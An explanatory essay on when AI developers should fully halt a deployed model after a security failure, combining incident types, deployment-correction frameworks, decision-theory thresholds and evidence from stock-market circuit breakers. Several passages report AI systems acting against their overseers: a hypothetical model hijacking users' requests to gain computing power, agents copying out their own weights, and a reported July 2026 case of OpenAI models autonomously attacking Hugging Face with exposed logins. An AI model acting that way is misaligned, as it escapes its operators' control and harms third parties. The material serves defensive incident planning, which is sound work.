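# When a developer should halt a deployed AI model everywhere after a security failure

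## What halting a deployed model means and which security failures raise the question

A halt, also called a full suspension, means withdrawing an AI model from all users, in every product and every place where it is offered. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can do this because their strongest models run on computers that they or their business partners control. Customers send requests over the internet and never hold the model itself. Anything less than a halt is a partial measure, such as banning some accounts, blocking one capability, slowing everyone's access or returning to an earlier version of the same model, and most people can keep working. The choice between a halt and a partial measure becomes urgent after a security failure, which is an event that breaches a model's safeguards, its weights, the systems that serve it or the limits on its own actions. Developers considered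 this choice only in planning documents until they faced real cases, including the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

### Where a deployed model runs

For practical purposes, a model is a very large file of numbers called weights. A neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a weight as the strength of one connection, which training adjusts when the network makes mistakes. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Inference is the computation that turns a request into an answer, and deployment means making inference available to users. Halting a model stops inference but leaves the weights on the disk, so the developer can undo the halt.

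Requests reach a deployed model by several routes. The most visible is the developer's own website or app. Other companies' software also sends requests automatically through the developer's application programming interface, or API, so people may depend on a model whose name they have never seen. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft resell access to models alongside the computing power they rent out. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) points out that some partners host copies of a model themselves, while others only receive access through the developer's API. Where a partner hosts the copy, the developer needs the partner to shut it down, and O'Brien and colleagues want contracts that oblige the partner to do so.

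"Everywhere" therefore means all of these routes, in all countries, for all outside customers. A block in one country is a partial measure. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a classification of responses to real AI incidents, gives the example of OpenAI cutting off Italy in 2023 after an order from the national data protection authority. A shutdown that exempts vetted customers is also partial. A developer that withdraws a model completely has still halted it, even if it offers a different, older one in its place.

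A halt ends service to outsiders but does not by itself end internal use. Developers' own staff run models, including unreleased ones, for research and testing, often with less protection. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported the view of the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that in many cases labs have not deployed safeguards internally. During a halt, engineers may still need to run the model in isolation to find the fault.

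### Five kinds of security failure

A bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Those safeguards include the model's training to refuse and often a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A bypass is called narrow if it unlocks one behaviour and universal if it unlocks a whole class of them. Halting the model stops both kinds at once, including for attackers the developer has not identified and so cannot ban. A halt cannot take back answers the model has already given, and it achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Much of its value therefore depends on the model's uplift, which is what the model lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow.

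Bypasses are too common for every one to justify a halt. A key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cited tests in which sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, got past safeguards about half the time. At that rate, a developer that halted after every bypass would have struggled to keep any model in service, which is one reason to grade bypasses by severity. The same update put open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, the uplift a halt removes will soon be available elsewhere.

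A halt does least against the theft of a model's weights, because the thieves can run their copy on their own chips, where the developer cannot switch it off. Openly published weights pose the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall such models, and that users can remove their safeguards more easily and run them where nobody is monitoring. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) mentions fine-tuning, a round of further training, as one way to remove the safeguards. A halt after a theft therefore cuts off paying customers but not the thieves. If the copying is still under way, the developer may be able to interrupt it by isolating the machines.

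Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. A halt stops the model from giving new answers, but rivals can still train on those already in circulation. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considered buying third parties' conversations harder to stop than direct attacks.

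The permanence of open weights helps users because a team with its own copy can keep working when a provider halts a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts it as a benefit that security teams can run open-weight models on their own infrastructure and depend less on a few closed providers.

An intruder who gets into the servers that run a model may be able to read customers' requests, alter the model's answers or tamper with its weights. A halt keeps users from sending new secrets to a compromised machine and from acting on altered answers. It doesn't remove the intruder, though, and if several models share the same servers, halting one leaves the others exposed. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls for tools that isolate affected machines and restore a saved copy of the model that engineers know to be safe. Those steps deal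 with the intrusion itself, and a halt gives engineers time to take them.

Exposure of users' data calls for a halt only while the service itself is exposing it, for instance by showing one customer another's conversations, because a halt can't recover data that has already leaked. A narrower measure is often enough. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* reports that when Microsoft's AI research team accidentally exposed internal data, the company revoked the access token, a kind of digital key, and investigated the possible impact.

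The last kind is unauthorised action by the model itself. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Each new step needs inference, so stopping inference stops the agent, but the effects of earlier steps persist. Passwords the agent has collected still work, programs it has left on other machines still run, and if it has copied out its own weights, the developer also has a case of theft. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, therefore recommends revoking the agent's credentials, blocking its outgoing traffic, freezing its queues of pending work and preserving the logs.

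Halting a model's public deployment can fail to stop an attack, as events in July 2026 showed. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an autonomous attack on its systems, and days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). The models were in internal testing, so switching off every public OpenAI product would have cut off a vast number of users without stopping the attack. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece from the Office of Rep. Lieu, used the episode to argue for a kill switch and added that the models had used exposed logins to enter at least four publicly available services. A kill switch for such a case has to cover internal runs, and someone still has to change the exposed logins.

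### From one banned user to full shutdown

O'Brien, Ee and Williams, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, use "deployment correction" for any restriction that a developer places on a model after release. They sort these restrictions into five categories.

| Family | Examples | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocking individuals or groups; restricting access to an approved list | Partial |
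| Limits on frequency | Caps on prompts, on calls to other software, on users or on applications | Partial |
| Limits on capabilities | Filtering outputs; shortening the text a model can take in; ending customers' fine-tuning; curbing autonomy | Partial |
| Limits on uses | Prohibiting high-stakes applications; offering narrower versions; cutting off tools | Partial |
| Shutdown | Removing the model from the market; powering off its servers; destroying it; barring redeployment until independent reviewers approve | Halt, if it covers every route |

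Developers can combine these. O'Brien and colleagues give a severe example of a threshold, which is clear evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. Even then, they propose something short of a halt. The developer would hold an emergency meeting, then keep access open for safety-critical customers and return everyone else to the previous generation of model.

A halt does appear in two of the paper's invented scenarios. In one, the weights of a competitor's model leak, and attackers use that model to write prompts that defeat a company's filters faster than its staff can patch them. The company considers keeping its vetted customers connected but decides against it because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. The paper's best reason for preferring a halt to a partial measure is that attackers can use the exceptions to get in.

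In the other scenario, a model begins hijacking users' requests at one in the morning to gain computing power. About 15% of answers are wrong in the first hour and about 30% by the end of the second, but people directly see only a tenth of the answers because software consumes the rest. An automatic limit suspends service for all but a few essential customers once users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. Leaving ordinary complaints aside, even if users flag every bad answer they see, they reach that limit only when 30% of all answers are bad. The security team then investigates until five o'clock and, with the chief executive asleep, its leader shuts the model down completely under authority granted in advance by the company's playbook.

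Much of the paper concerns such preparation. O'Brien and colleagues ask developers to work out how catastrophes could happen, write down the triggers (the observations or thresholds that set off a response), and name and train the people who may act. Developers should also agree on fallbacks with safety-critical customers, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators, and reserve the right in their contracts to restrict service. These steps matter because a shutdown can break customers' products, could cause deaths in some industries, and can send business to less careful competitors. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many users could come to depend on either. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would become more reluctant to withdraw models as dependence grew. They had no data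 on this, and their scenarios are illustrations, but the worry has become more relevant. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI in their daily lives by early 2026.

### What later work adds

Tech Policy Press (2024) published a review that found that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all lacked detailed plans for incidents after release. A year later, OpenAI described formal response plans, with escalation thresholds and on-call staff, in a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). In July 2026, however, *AI Security Priorities* still called response practices across the field "fragmented and sometimes improvised", and asked for tested playbooks that specify when to revoke API access or roll a model back.

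Governments have concentrated on grading and reporting incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinese guidelines from September 2025 with four levels of severity. It also reports that the EU's voluntary code of practice gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and that California gives them 24 hours to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines do not determine when a developer must stop the service. For loss of control, in which an AI system escapes effective human oversight, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response.

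*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic interventions that reset quickly for accidents, such as several AI systems interacting faster than people can follow, because these tend to end once something breaks the connection between the systems. An AI system that is working against its operators will adapt to whatever they do, so for that case the paper recommends a planned series of escalating steps under human authority. It also insists on removing the threat before relaxing containment, since otherwise the original danger returns. The framework is conceptual and concerns catastrophes, up to the shutdown of national power grids. It leaves aside detection and verification, which are much of the difficulty for a developer facing an ambiguous alarm.

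### Trading halts and product recalls as evidence

Full halts of AI models are too few and too recent to support many conclusions on their own. Both O'Brien and colleagues and Gruetzemacher look to stock exchanges, where a market-wide circuit breaker automatically stops trading on all exchanges when a share index falls by a set percentage. Much as with a served model, harm spreads quickly, activity can be stopped centrally, and some of the burden falls on bystanders. Exchanges also publish their thresholds in advance and record prices by the second, so economists can study the effects of a halt.

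Product recalls are slower and messier than trading halts, but they are closer to the AI case in one respect, because the maker has to judge whether a defect is real and serious before anyone fully understands it. Recalls also leave a record of how products returned to the market, which a trading halt of a few minutes does not. Unlike a manufacturer, an AI developer has no goods to collect from customers' homes, unless it has published the model's weights, which nobody can be made to return.

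O'Brien and colleagues closed with a list of unsolved problems, four of which apply equally to markets, recalls and AI incidents. The first is what should trigger a halt. The second is what losses a false alarm causes, and who bears them, when the danger was absent or too small to justify stopping. The third is what criteria a developer must meet before the model returns to service. The fourth is whether to leave the decision to a fixed rule, a named person, or a rule that starts the halt and a person who chooses when to end it.

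## Halting as a choice between two errors

A developer that receives an ambiguous warning can err by halting a model that nobody was exploiting, which is a false alarm, or by continuing to serve a model that attackers are using, which is a missed alarm. Requiring stronger evidence before a halt reduces false alarms but increases missed ones. The right evidence threshold depends on how much harm each error would do, and decision theory can be used to calculate it from those harms.

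Engineers who fit circuit breakers to electrical systems decide in advance when a system should halt. In *Circuit breakers*, Moser (1990) described this decision as a choice between temporarily losing the use of a system and running a higher risk of permanent damage to it.

### When a halt beats doing nothing

Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Let h be the harm that a halt would prevent in each hour if the danger is real, and let c be the hourly cost of the halt. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p·h an hour. Halting costs c an hour whether or not the danger is real. The halt is therefore the cheaper choice when p·h is greater than c, or

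p > c/h

Counting the errors separately gives the same answer. A false alarm causes a loss of c. A missed alarm causes a net loss of h − c, because halting would have prevented a loss of h but caused a loss of c. The developer should halt when p(h − c) is greater than (1 − p)c, which simplifies to the inequality above.

The threshold can be low. Suppose, using invented figures, that a real attack does $10 million of preventable harm an hour and a halt costs $0.5 million an hour. The threshold is then 0.5/10, or 5%. A developer that halts when p is just above 5% will halt for a false alarm about nineteen times in twenty. The policy is still right, because an hour of the one real attack would cost as much as twenty hours of halting.

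The figure for h should count only the harm that attackers could not do without the model. If they could do 80% of the damage with a freely available model, the halt prevents only $2 million of damage an hour and the threshold rises to 25%. If h is smaller than c, as is usually the case after a theft of weights, no probability is high enough to justify a halt.

Estimates of c tend to be too low because, as Moser noted, the designer of a breaker thinks about the intended users and leaves out people who have found other uses for the system. An AI developer has many such users behind its API. A developer can also make the opposite mistake, because it loses revenue during a halt but may never pay for the losses of an attack's victims, who are often strangers to it.

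### When a partial measure is enough

A developer can usually take a partial measure instead. Suppose the measure removes a share a of the harm at a share b of the cost of a halt. Its expected hourly cost is p·h·(1 − a) + b·c, which is the harm that still gets through plus the price of the measure. A halt, at cost c, beats it only when

p·h·(1 − a) > c·(1 − b)

The left side is the extra harm the halt prevents, and the right side is the halt's extra cost. In the same example, a partial measure might remove 90% of the harm at 5% of the cost. The halt is then the better choice only if p × $10 million × 0.1 is greater than $0.5 million × 0.95, so p has to exceed 47.5%. The partial measure is better than doing nothing once p exceeds about 0.3%.

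| Probability that the danger is real | Doing nothing | Partial measure | Halt | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $26,000 | $500,000 | Doing nothing |
| 5% | $500,000 | $75,000 | $500,000 | Partial measure |
| 20% | $2,000,000 | $225,000 | $500,000 | Partial measure |
| 60% | $6,000,000 | $625,000 | $500,000 | Halt |

*Expected cost per hour in the illustrative example.*

Having a good partial measure available raises the threshold for a halt from 5% to nearly 50%. The result is very sensitive to a, the share of the harm that the measure removes. If attackers can break into the accounts that the developer has left connected, as in one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, the measure might remove only half of the harm, and the threshold drops to 9.5%. If the measure removes more than about 95%, a halt is never the better choice, even when the attack is certain. People who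 disagree about whether to halt may therefore be disagreeing about a, which is hard to estimate in the first hours of an incident because the developer doesn't yet know how the attackers are getting in.

### What a single alarm proves

The formulas need a probability, and a detector supplies only an alarm. Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 95% of real attacks, which is its sensitivity, and for 1% of harmless events, which is its false-positive rate. That sounds like strong evidence. But suppose also that only one event in 1,000 is a real attack. Bayes' rule, which combines this starting probability (the prior) with the new evidence, gives the probability that an alarm is genuine:

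(0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 8.7%

In an example with 100,000 events, 100 are real attacks, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless events, so 999 of its 1,094 alarms are false.

At an 8.7% probability that an alarm reflects a real attack, a halt is better than doing nothing in the example but much worse than the partial measure. A developer that halted at every alarm would stop its service more than a thousand times to catch 95 attacks. Raising the detector's sensitivity to 100% would increase the probability only to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would increase it to 48.7%, just enough to justify a halt over the partial measure.

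A second alarm can raise the probability of a real failure more than improving the detector can. If another detector with the same error rates also fires, and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, that probability rises from 8.7% to about 90%. But independence is hard to achieve. Two classifiers trained on similar data may both flag the same harmless biology homework, and then the second alarm adds almost no evidence.

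### Pausing to investigate

The developer can also gather more evidence. Suppose the attack, if real, will last 24 hours, and an hour's investigation will show whether it is real. The developer has just seen the alarm described above, so p is 8.7%.

| Plan | Expected cost over 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | $20.8 million |
| Halt for the whole day | $12.0 million |
| Keep the partial measure for the whole day | $2.7 million |
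| Halt for an hour, investigate, then stay halted only if the attack is real | $1.5 million |
| Use the partial measure for an hour, investigate, then halt only if the attack is real | $1.1 million |

*Costs in the illustrative example, assuming that the investigation gives a certain answer.*

The one-hour pause is worth its cost because it is likely to spare users 23 hours of unnecessary interruption, and it stops the attack from the start if the attack is real. Investigating with only the partial measure in place costs even less, provided that engineers can work as fast with the service running. If the investigation would take nearly seven hours on a live service, the one-hour pause is the better plan. But a pause can also have one-off costs, such as ruined jobs and customers who leave for good. If these exceed about $1.2 million, keeping the partial measure in place all day costs less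 than the pause.

All of this assumes that the developer learns something from the investigation. Magnani and Munro (2018), in *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers*, tested that condition in a laboratory market. Participants held an asset that they might later have to sell at a loss, and public signals gradually showed how likely this was. Each sale lowered the price for everyone still holding the asset, so participants had a reason to sell before the signals were reliable. As a group they would have done best to hold until the end, but on average they sold too early. A trading halt raised their welfare when the signals arriving during it were accurate. When those signals were poor, the halt lowered their welfare and in some sessions led them to sell even earlier.

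The experiment used an artificial market and small stakes suited to students, but its lesson applies more generally. A pause helps only if better evidence will arrive before it ends. An AI developer gets that evidence from logs and from people able to read them. A halt may even reduce the evidence, since attackers who have lost access stop sending the requests that would help engineers trace them.

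### Rare disasters and harm that nobody can undo

Nobody knows in advance how bad a real attack will be, so h must be an average over the possibilities. When harm is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases account for most of the total, the average is far above the typical case. Suppose 99 real attacks in 100 would do $1 million of harm an hour and the hundredth would do $901 million. The average is still $10 million and the threshold is still 5%. But a developer that estimated h from twelve past attacks would have an 89% chance of seeing only $1 million attacks, in which case it would set its threshold at 50%.

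Some distributions of harm have no finite average. If the probability of harm greater than x falls only in proportion to 1/x, the average keeps growing as one includes larger cases, and c/h shrinks towards zero. Taken literally, the rule would then require a permanent halt on the slightest suspicion. Capping h at the largest loss that could physically occur avoids this, but the cap is a guess, and it determines the threshold. A halt that cuts off a hospital could also have rare and terrible results, so a developer that counts extreme cases in h has to count them in c too.

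When harm is irreversible, h includes its later effects. If an attacker obtains a weapon design during an hour of service, h for that hour includes all the harm the design later makes possible. It excludes harm that has already happened. A developer can restart a model an hour after a mistaken halt but can never withdraw a leaked design. This is a reason to halt first and investigate afterwards when a design could leak in the next hour. The reason is weaker when the halt itself does lasting damage.

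### Why a halt can calm a market

The formulas treat p and h as unaffected by whether anyone expects a halt. But people respond to the prospect of a halt, and economists have studied these responses most closely in stock markets.

The classic argument for halts concerns missing information. Greenwald and Stein (1991), in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, started from the limits of the orders that traders can place. A market order goes through at whatever price is available, which the buyer doesn't know in advance. A limit order fixes the worst acceptable price, but the trader has to choose it without knowing what everyone else is doing. Neither lets traders use all the information they would need to reach the price at which supply and demand balance.

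Buyers' uncertainty about the price they will pay matters little in ordinary trading. When a huge wave of selling arrives, that uncertainty makes them hold back, as Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (1999) summarised the argument in *An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers*. Prices then fall further than the news justifies. A halt gives traders time to learn how large the imbalance is, which reduces the risk of placing an order and brings buyers back. Greenwald and Stein claimed only that properly designed halts may help a market absorb large shocks.

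Kodres pointed out in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?* (2020) that a trading halt also gives exchanges time to finish processing trades. It gives clearing houses, which guarantee that both sides of a trade pay, time to check that their members can still pay. She thought this mattered for trust, because investors who suspect that their orders are not going through have a second reason to panic.

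### The rush before the halt

*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) describes how the threat of a halt leads traders to trade earlier than they otherwise would, to avoid being shut out. Their rush can make prices more variable and push them further in the direction they were already moving, which brings the halt closer. This is called the magnet effect. Subrahmanyam also considers a halt that covers two markets, a large one and a smaller, less liquid satellite. Traders move from the large market to the satellite, and the price swings move with them.

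Some traders respond to halting rules by placing smaller orders. Subrahmanyam (1997), in *The ex ante effects of trade halting rules on informed trading strategies*, looked at investors who want to profit from private information before it becomes public. They avoid very large orders, which might trigger a halt. Dealers who trade with small investors then face a greater risk of dealing with someone better informed, so they charge small investors more.

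How tight to make the trigger is again a choice between two errors. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) models a market in which some investors sell because they need cash now, and others sell only because they fear a later shock that will leave everyone needing cash. Stopping the fearful sellers can prevent waste, but stopping the investors who need cash does harm, and a regulator may be unable to tell them apart. If many investors probably need cash now, a loose trigger is best. If a later shock is moderately likely, early selling does a lot of damage and a tight trigger is better. If a later shock is possible but unlikely, a trigger that is too tight backfires, because it limits the losses from selling too soon and so makes doing so more attractive.

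### How a halt can raise volatility without panic

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, showed that the magnet effect can arise without panic, in a market where all investors plan ahead and prices adjust until every share has a willing owner. The mechanism is easiest to see in a draft of the same title by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), which assumes two groups of investors who disagree about how fast the economy will grow. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy extra shares. Both groups care about their wealth at the end of the day and avoid any position that could leave them with nothing. If the share price falls by a set percentage, trading stops for the rest of the day.

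Without a breaker, the price lies between what the optimists and the pessimists each think the shares are worth, and whoever has more wealth has more influence on it. If S₁ and S₂ are the two valuations and w₁ and w₂ are the groups' shares of total wealth, the price S satisfies

1/S = w₁/S₁ + w₂/S₂

Nobody can adjust a position after trading stops, so at that moment holding shares with borrowed money becomes too dangerous, and the optimists have to sell the shares they bought with loans. Only the pessimists can buy them. The price must fall until the pessimists are willing to put all their wealth into shares, so it drops to the lower of S₁ and S₂, even if the pessimists own only a small part of the market. The optimists know this beforehand and begin selling as the trigger approaches, so bad news moves the price more than it would without a circuit breaker.

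In the draft's main numerical example, the optimists own 90% of the wealth, trading stops after a 5% fall, and the shares' underlying value has a daily volatility of 3%. If the price nears the trigger a quarter of the way through the day, volatility reaches about 6%, nearly twice what it would be without a circuit breaker. Three quarters of the way through, it reaches only 4.5%, because investors could be stuck for less time. The effect on the price is smaller, at most 1.2% early in the day and 0.3% late.

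The draft defines the magnet effect as the increase, caused by having a breaker in place, in the probability that the price reaches the trigger within a given time. This increase is negligible when the price is far from the trigger and grows as the price approaches it. A regulator who uses records from before the breaker existed will therefore underestimate how often it will go off, and may set it too tight. The breaker makes the largest daily price ranges rarer but medium-sized ones more common.

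These numbers assume that the market stays closed for the rest of the day. A fifteen-minute halt traps investors for much less time and should frighten them less. In the laboratory markets run by Ackert and colleagues, the threat of closure for the rest of a trading period sped up trading.

The final paper compared the predictions with real trades. According to Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an account published by MIT's business school, the economists used transactions from 2013 to 2020 in a heavily traded futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. They measured how far the market was from the nearest trigger. As the distance shrank, volatility rose at an increasing rate, sharp falls became more likely relative to sharp rises, and trading volume went up, as the theory predicts. But falling markets tend to be volatile anyway, and there was no second American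 market without a breaker to compare, so the data can't cleanly separate the effect of the breaker from that of the fall.

Whether the breaker leaves investors better or worse off depends on why they trade. In the 2017 draft, Chen and colleagues found that it reduced welfare because it stopped people from sharing risk, although it also protected investors with mistaken beliefs from losing more money on them. By 2024 they had found that a breaker does harm when most trading is done to share risk, but can do good when enough of it is irrational speculation.

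According to Vereckey, Hui Chen, one of the economists, concluded that regulators should set wider triggers in markets that normally move a lot and look for direct signs that trading has broken down instead of relying on price alone. American breakers went off four times in March 2020, but Chen saw no obvious signs of breakdown as prices neared the trigger and thought the market would probably have managed without the halts. Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2019) reached a similar view in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, using a model in which a trigger based on volatility weakened the magnet effect that a trigger based on price created.

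### Fixed triggers or human judgement

If traders rush because they can see the trigger coming, one remedy is to make it harder to predict. In *On rules versus discretion in procedures to halt trade* (1995), Subrahmanyam compared halts triggered automatically by a price with halts that officials order case by case. He set out the arguments again in *Stock market circuit breakers* (2012), a review for the British government.

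The main argument for discretion is that officials can use more information than an automatic trigger can. A large fall in price may mean that trading has broken down, in which case a halt protects people who can't watch the market all day. It may also mean that the shares are worth less than everyone thought, in which case a halt only delays the correct price. An automatic trigger responds the same way in both cases. Officials can also allow for differences between markets and periods, and traders have less reason to rush to trade before a halt because they can't predict exactly when officials will act.

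Unpredictability also has a drawback, because investors who think that officials might halt trading arbitrarily may lose trust in the market. Small investors who don't know the rules well are the most likely to worry. Subrahmanyam suggested giving exchanges the discretion to halt trading, partly to deter badly designed trading programs, and having them use it very rarely. If regulators insisted on an automatic trigger, he wanted it to respond only to extreme moves and to apply across all markets at once, so that trouble couldn't move from one market to another.

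These arguments are theoretical, and the economist who made them doubted the value of halts in general, but they bear directly on the thresholds above. An official who can consult several independent signals can estimate p more accurately than a rule based on one number. For a rare event, the estimate could be 8.7% with one signal and 90% with several.

### Which of these effects to expect in AI services

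The incentive to act before access ends also applies to AI services, but the volatility figures do not, because an AI service has no share price that has to fall until someone is willing to buy.

Attackers with a working bypass are in much the same position as Subrahmanyam's traders. If they expect a halt, they have reason to use the bypass immediately, run as many requests as they can and save the answers. If a share m of the harm that a halt would have prevented happens before the halt begins, the halt prevents only h·(1 − m), and the threshold for halting becomes c/(h·(1 − m)). In the worked example, if attackers bring half of the harm forward, the threshold doubles from 5% to 10%. This requires attackers to know that a halt is near. A developer, unlike an exchange, can keep its exact triggers secret and avoid warning attackers that it has noticed them. But customers then can't check whether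 the developer followed its own rule, so the problem of trust returns.

Patient attackers can spread requests over many accounts and keep each below the level that draws attention, much as investors split a large order to avoid a halt. A trigger based on volume alone will then catch only the careless ones. Attackers can also switch to another company's model, much as traders move to a satellite market.

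Honest customers who expect a halt may also hurry to finish jobs and download results, and the sudden surge could look like an attack. The regulator in Bongaerts and colleagues' paper has a similar problem, because it can't tell needy sellers from fearful ones. Over a longer period, expecting halts can be useful. The optimists in Chen and colleagues' paper borrow less as a halt approaches. Similarly, a company that expects its AI provider to halt now and then can keep a second provider ready, which makes every later halt less disruptive.

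Greenwald and Stein's argument applies less easily to AI. In their account, a trading halt works by bringing buyers back, but an AI service has no hesitant buyers whose return would end a security failure. The nearest equivalent is Kodres's point about machinery, because a halt gives engineers time to patch a safeguard or change stolen passwords before requests resume.

If an employee's report of a security failure automatically shuts down the company's main product, employees have a reason to keep quiet, wait for more proof or describe the problem as something milder. This likely reaction has no counterpart in the trading models, because an exchange reads its trigger directly from prices, while an AI developer often learns of a failure from an employee. Suppose that, in the base-rate example, the staff who receive warnings pass on only half of the genuine ones. The detector still catches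 95% of attacks, but the company acts on only 47.5%, and missed alarms rise from 5% of attacks to 52.5%. The trading research does not measure how strong the temptation to underreport is. A developer can weaken it by having a report start an investigation, or a partial measure, before anyone considers a halt.

An automatic trigger also gives attackers a new target. A rival or vandal who learns what sets it off can fake an attack and shut the service down for everyone. The developer loses c for each hour of the halt, and each faked alarm lowers the probability that the next one is real.

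## Market-wide trading halts: triggers, length and reopening

American stock exchanges have had a market-wide circuit breaker since 1988. It stopped trading on one day before 2020 and on four days in March 2020. Regulators and exchanges rewrote the rule twice, after it halted trading needlessly in 1997 and after it failed to halt a crash in 2010. These failures show how a halt planned in advance can go wrong. South Korea has a similar rule, which halted its main market ten times between March and early November 2026.

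### From index points to percentages

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. A presidential commission led by Nicholas Brady partly blamed portfolio insurance, a strategy that required investors to sell more index futures as prices fell. (Index futures let people bet on an index without buying its shares.) Kodres noted that later studies questioned how much this selling mattered. The commission also saw that stock and futures trading had to halt together, because traders would move to futures if only the stock exchange halted.

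The commission also argued that a severe enough crash will stop a market anyway, so the choice was between halts designed in advance and "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". That phrase appears in the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which is also the fullest account of how the rule developed.

Under the 1988 rule, trading stopped for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day and for two hours if it fell 400. Those were falls of 12% and 19% at the time. But the index kept rising, so a fixed number of points became a smaller percentage. In January 1997 the exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points, which by then were falls of only 5.4% and 8.5%.

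The breaker first went off at 2:36 p.m. on 27 October 1997, when the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.54%, and trading stopped for half an hour. (The original 250-point trigger would have been a fall of about 3%.) When the market reopened, the index dropped another 200 points in 24 minutes, which set off the second trigger and closed the market for the rest of the day.

Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, found that the Dow had fallen by at least 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945. They saw little evidence that traders were struggling to find anyone to trade with, the problem a halt is meant to relieve. The industry also suspected that the triggers were too close together, and that the threat of closure for the day had encouraged people to sell once the first halt ended. Connault (2020), writing for the stock exchange IEX, quotes the official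 verdict that the halt was "needless at best". In April 1998 the exchanges switched to percentage triggers of 10%, 20% and 30%.

An AI developer that sets its trigger at a fixed number of flagged requests will have the same problem when its customer base grows. Using a percentage of all requests avoids this, but an attack of a given size then becomes a smaller share of traffic as the service grows.

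### The flash crash and the 2012 rule

The new triggers turned out to be too high. On 6 May 2010 a mutual fund used an automated program to sell $4.1 billion of index futures in 20 minutes, according to Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020), and that market ran short of buyers. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. the Dow fell about 9%, and some shares traded for as little as a penny. The Dow then rebounded within minutes.

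The fall never reached 10%, so the breaker did not go off. Even a 10% fall would not have triggered it, because the first-level halt didn't apply after 2:30 p.m. The only pause came at about 2:45, when the futures exchange's software stopped trading in the main S&P 500 contract for five seconds.

In 2012, the SEC approved a redesign that replaced the Dow with the S&P 500, a much broader index, and lowered the triggers to 7%, 13% and 20%. The redesign also shortened the first two halts and extended the hours in which they could happen. Separate limits, called Limit Up-Limit Down, now pause trading in a single share when its price moves too far too fast. The market-wide rule was a pilot for ten years, until the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) made it permanent.

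| Year of rule | Triggers | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points (12% and 19%) | 1 hour; 2 hours |
| 1996 | Unchanged | 30 minutes; 1 hour |
| 1997 | 350 and 550 points (5.4% and 8.5%) | 30 minutes; 1 hour |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% | 1 hour; 2 hours; rest of the day |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% | 15 minutes; 15 minutes; rest of the day |

*The main versions of the American rule. Percentages in brackets are those when the triggers took effect. Before 2012, halts late in the day had different lengths.*

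The MWCB Working Group described these changes as a pendulum and conceded that nobody can set the levels with "surgical precision". Each change corrected the most recent error. The triggers were widened after the 1997 halt, which was a false alarm, and narrowed after they failed to halt trading during the flash crash.

### How a halt begins

Early each morning, a central data processor calculates the day's three trigger levels from the S&P 500's previous close. Once regular trading opens at 9:30, the processor receives a new index value every second. If the index falls 7% below that close, the processor alerts the exchanges. Each exchange then issues a halt for the shares it lists, and the other exchanges that trade those shares follow.

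The 7% halt can happen only once a day, so once the market reopens, trading continues unless the fall reaches 13%. That triggers another 15-minute halt. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m., when a 15-minute halt would leave at most 20 minutes before the close. A 20% fall at any time closes the market for the rest of the day.

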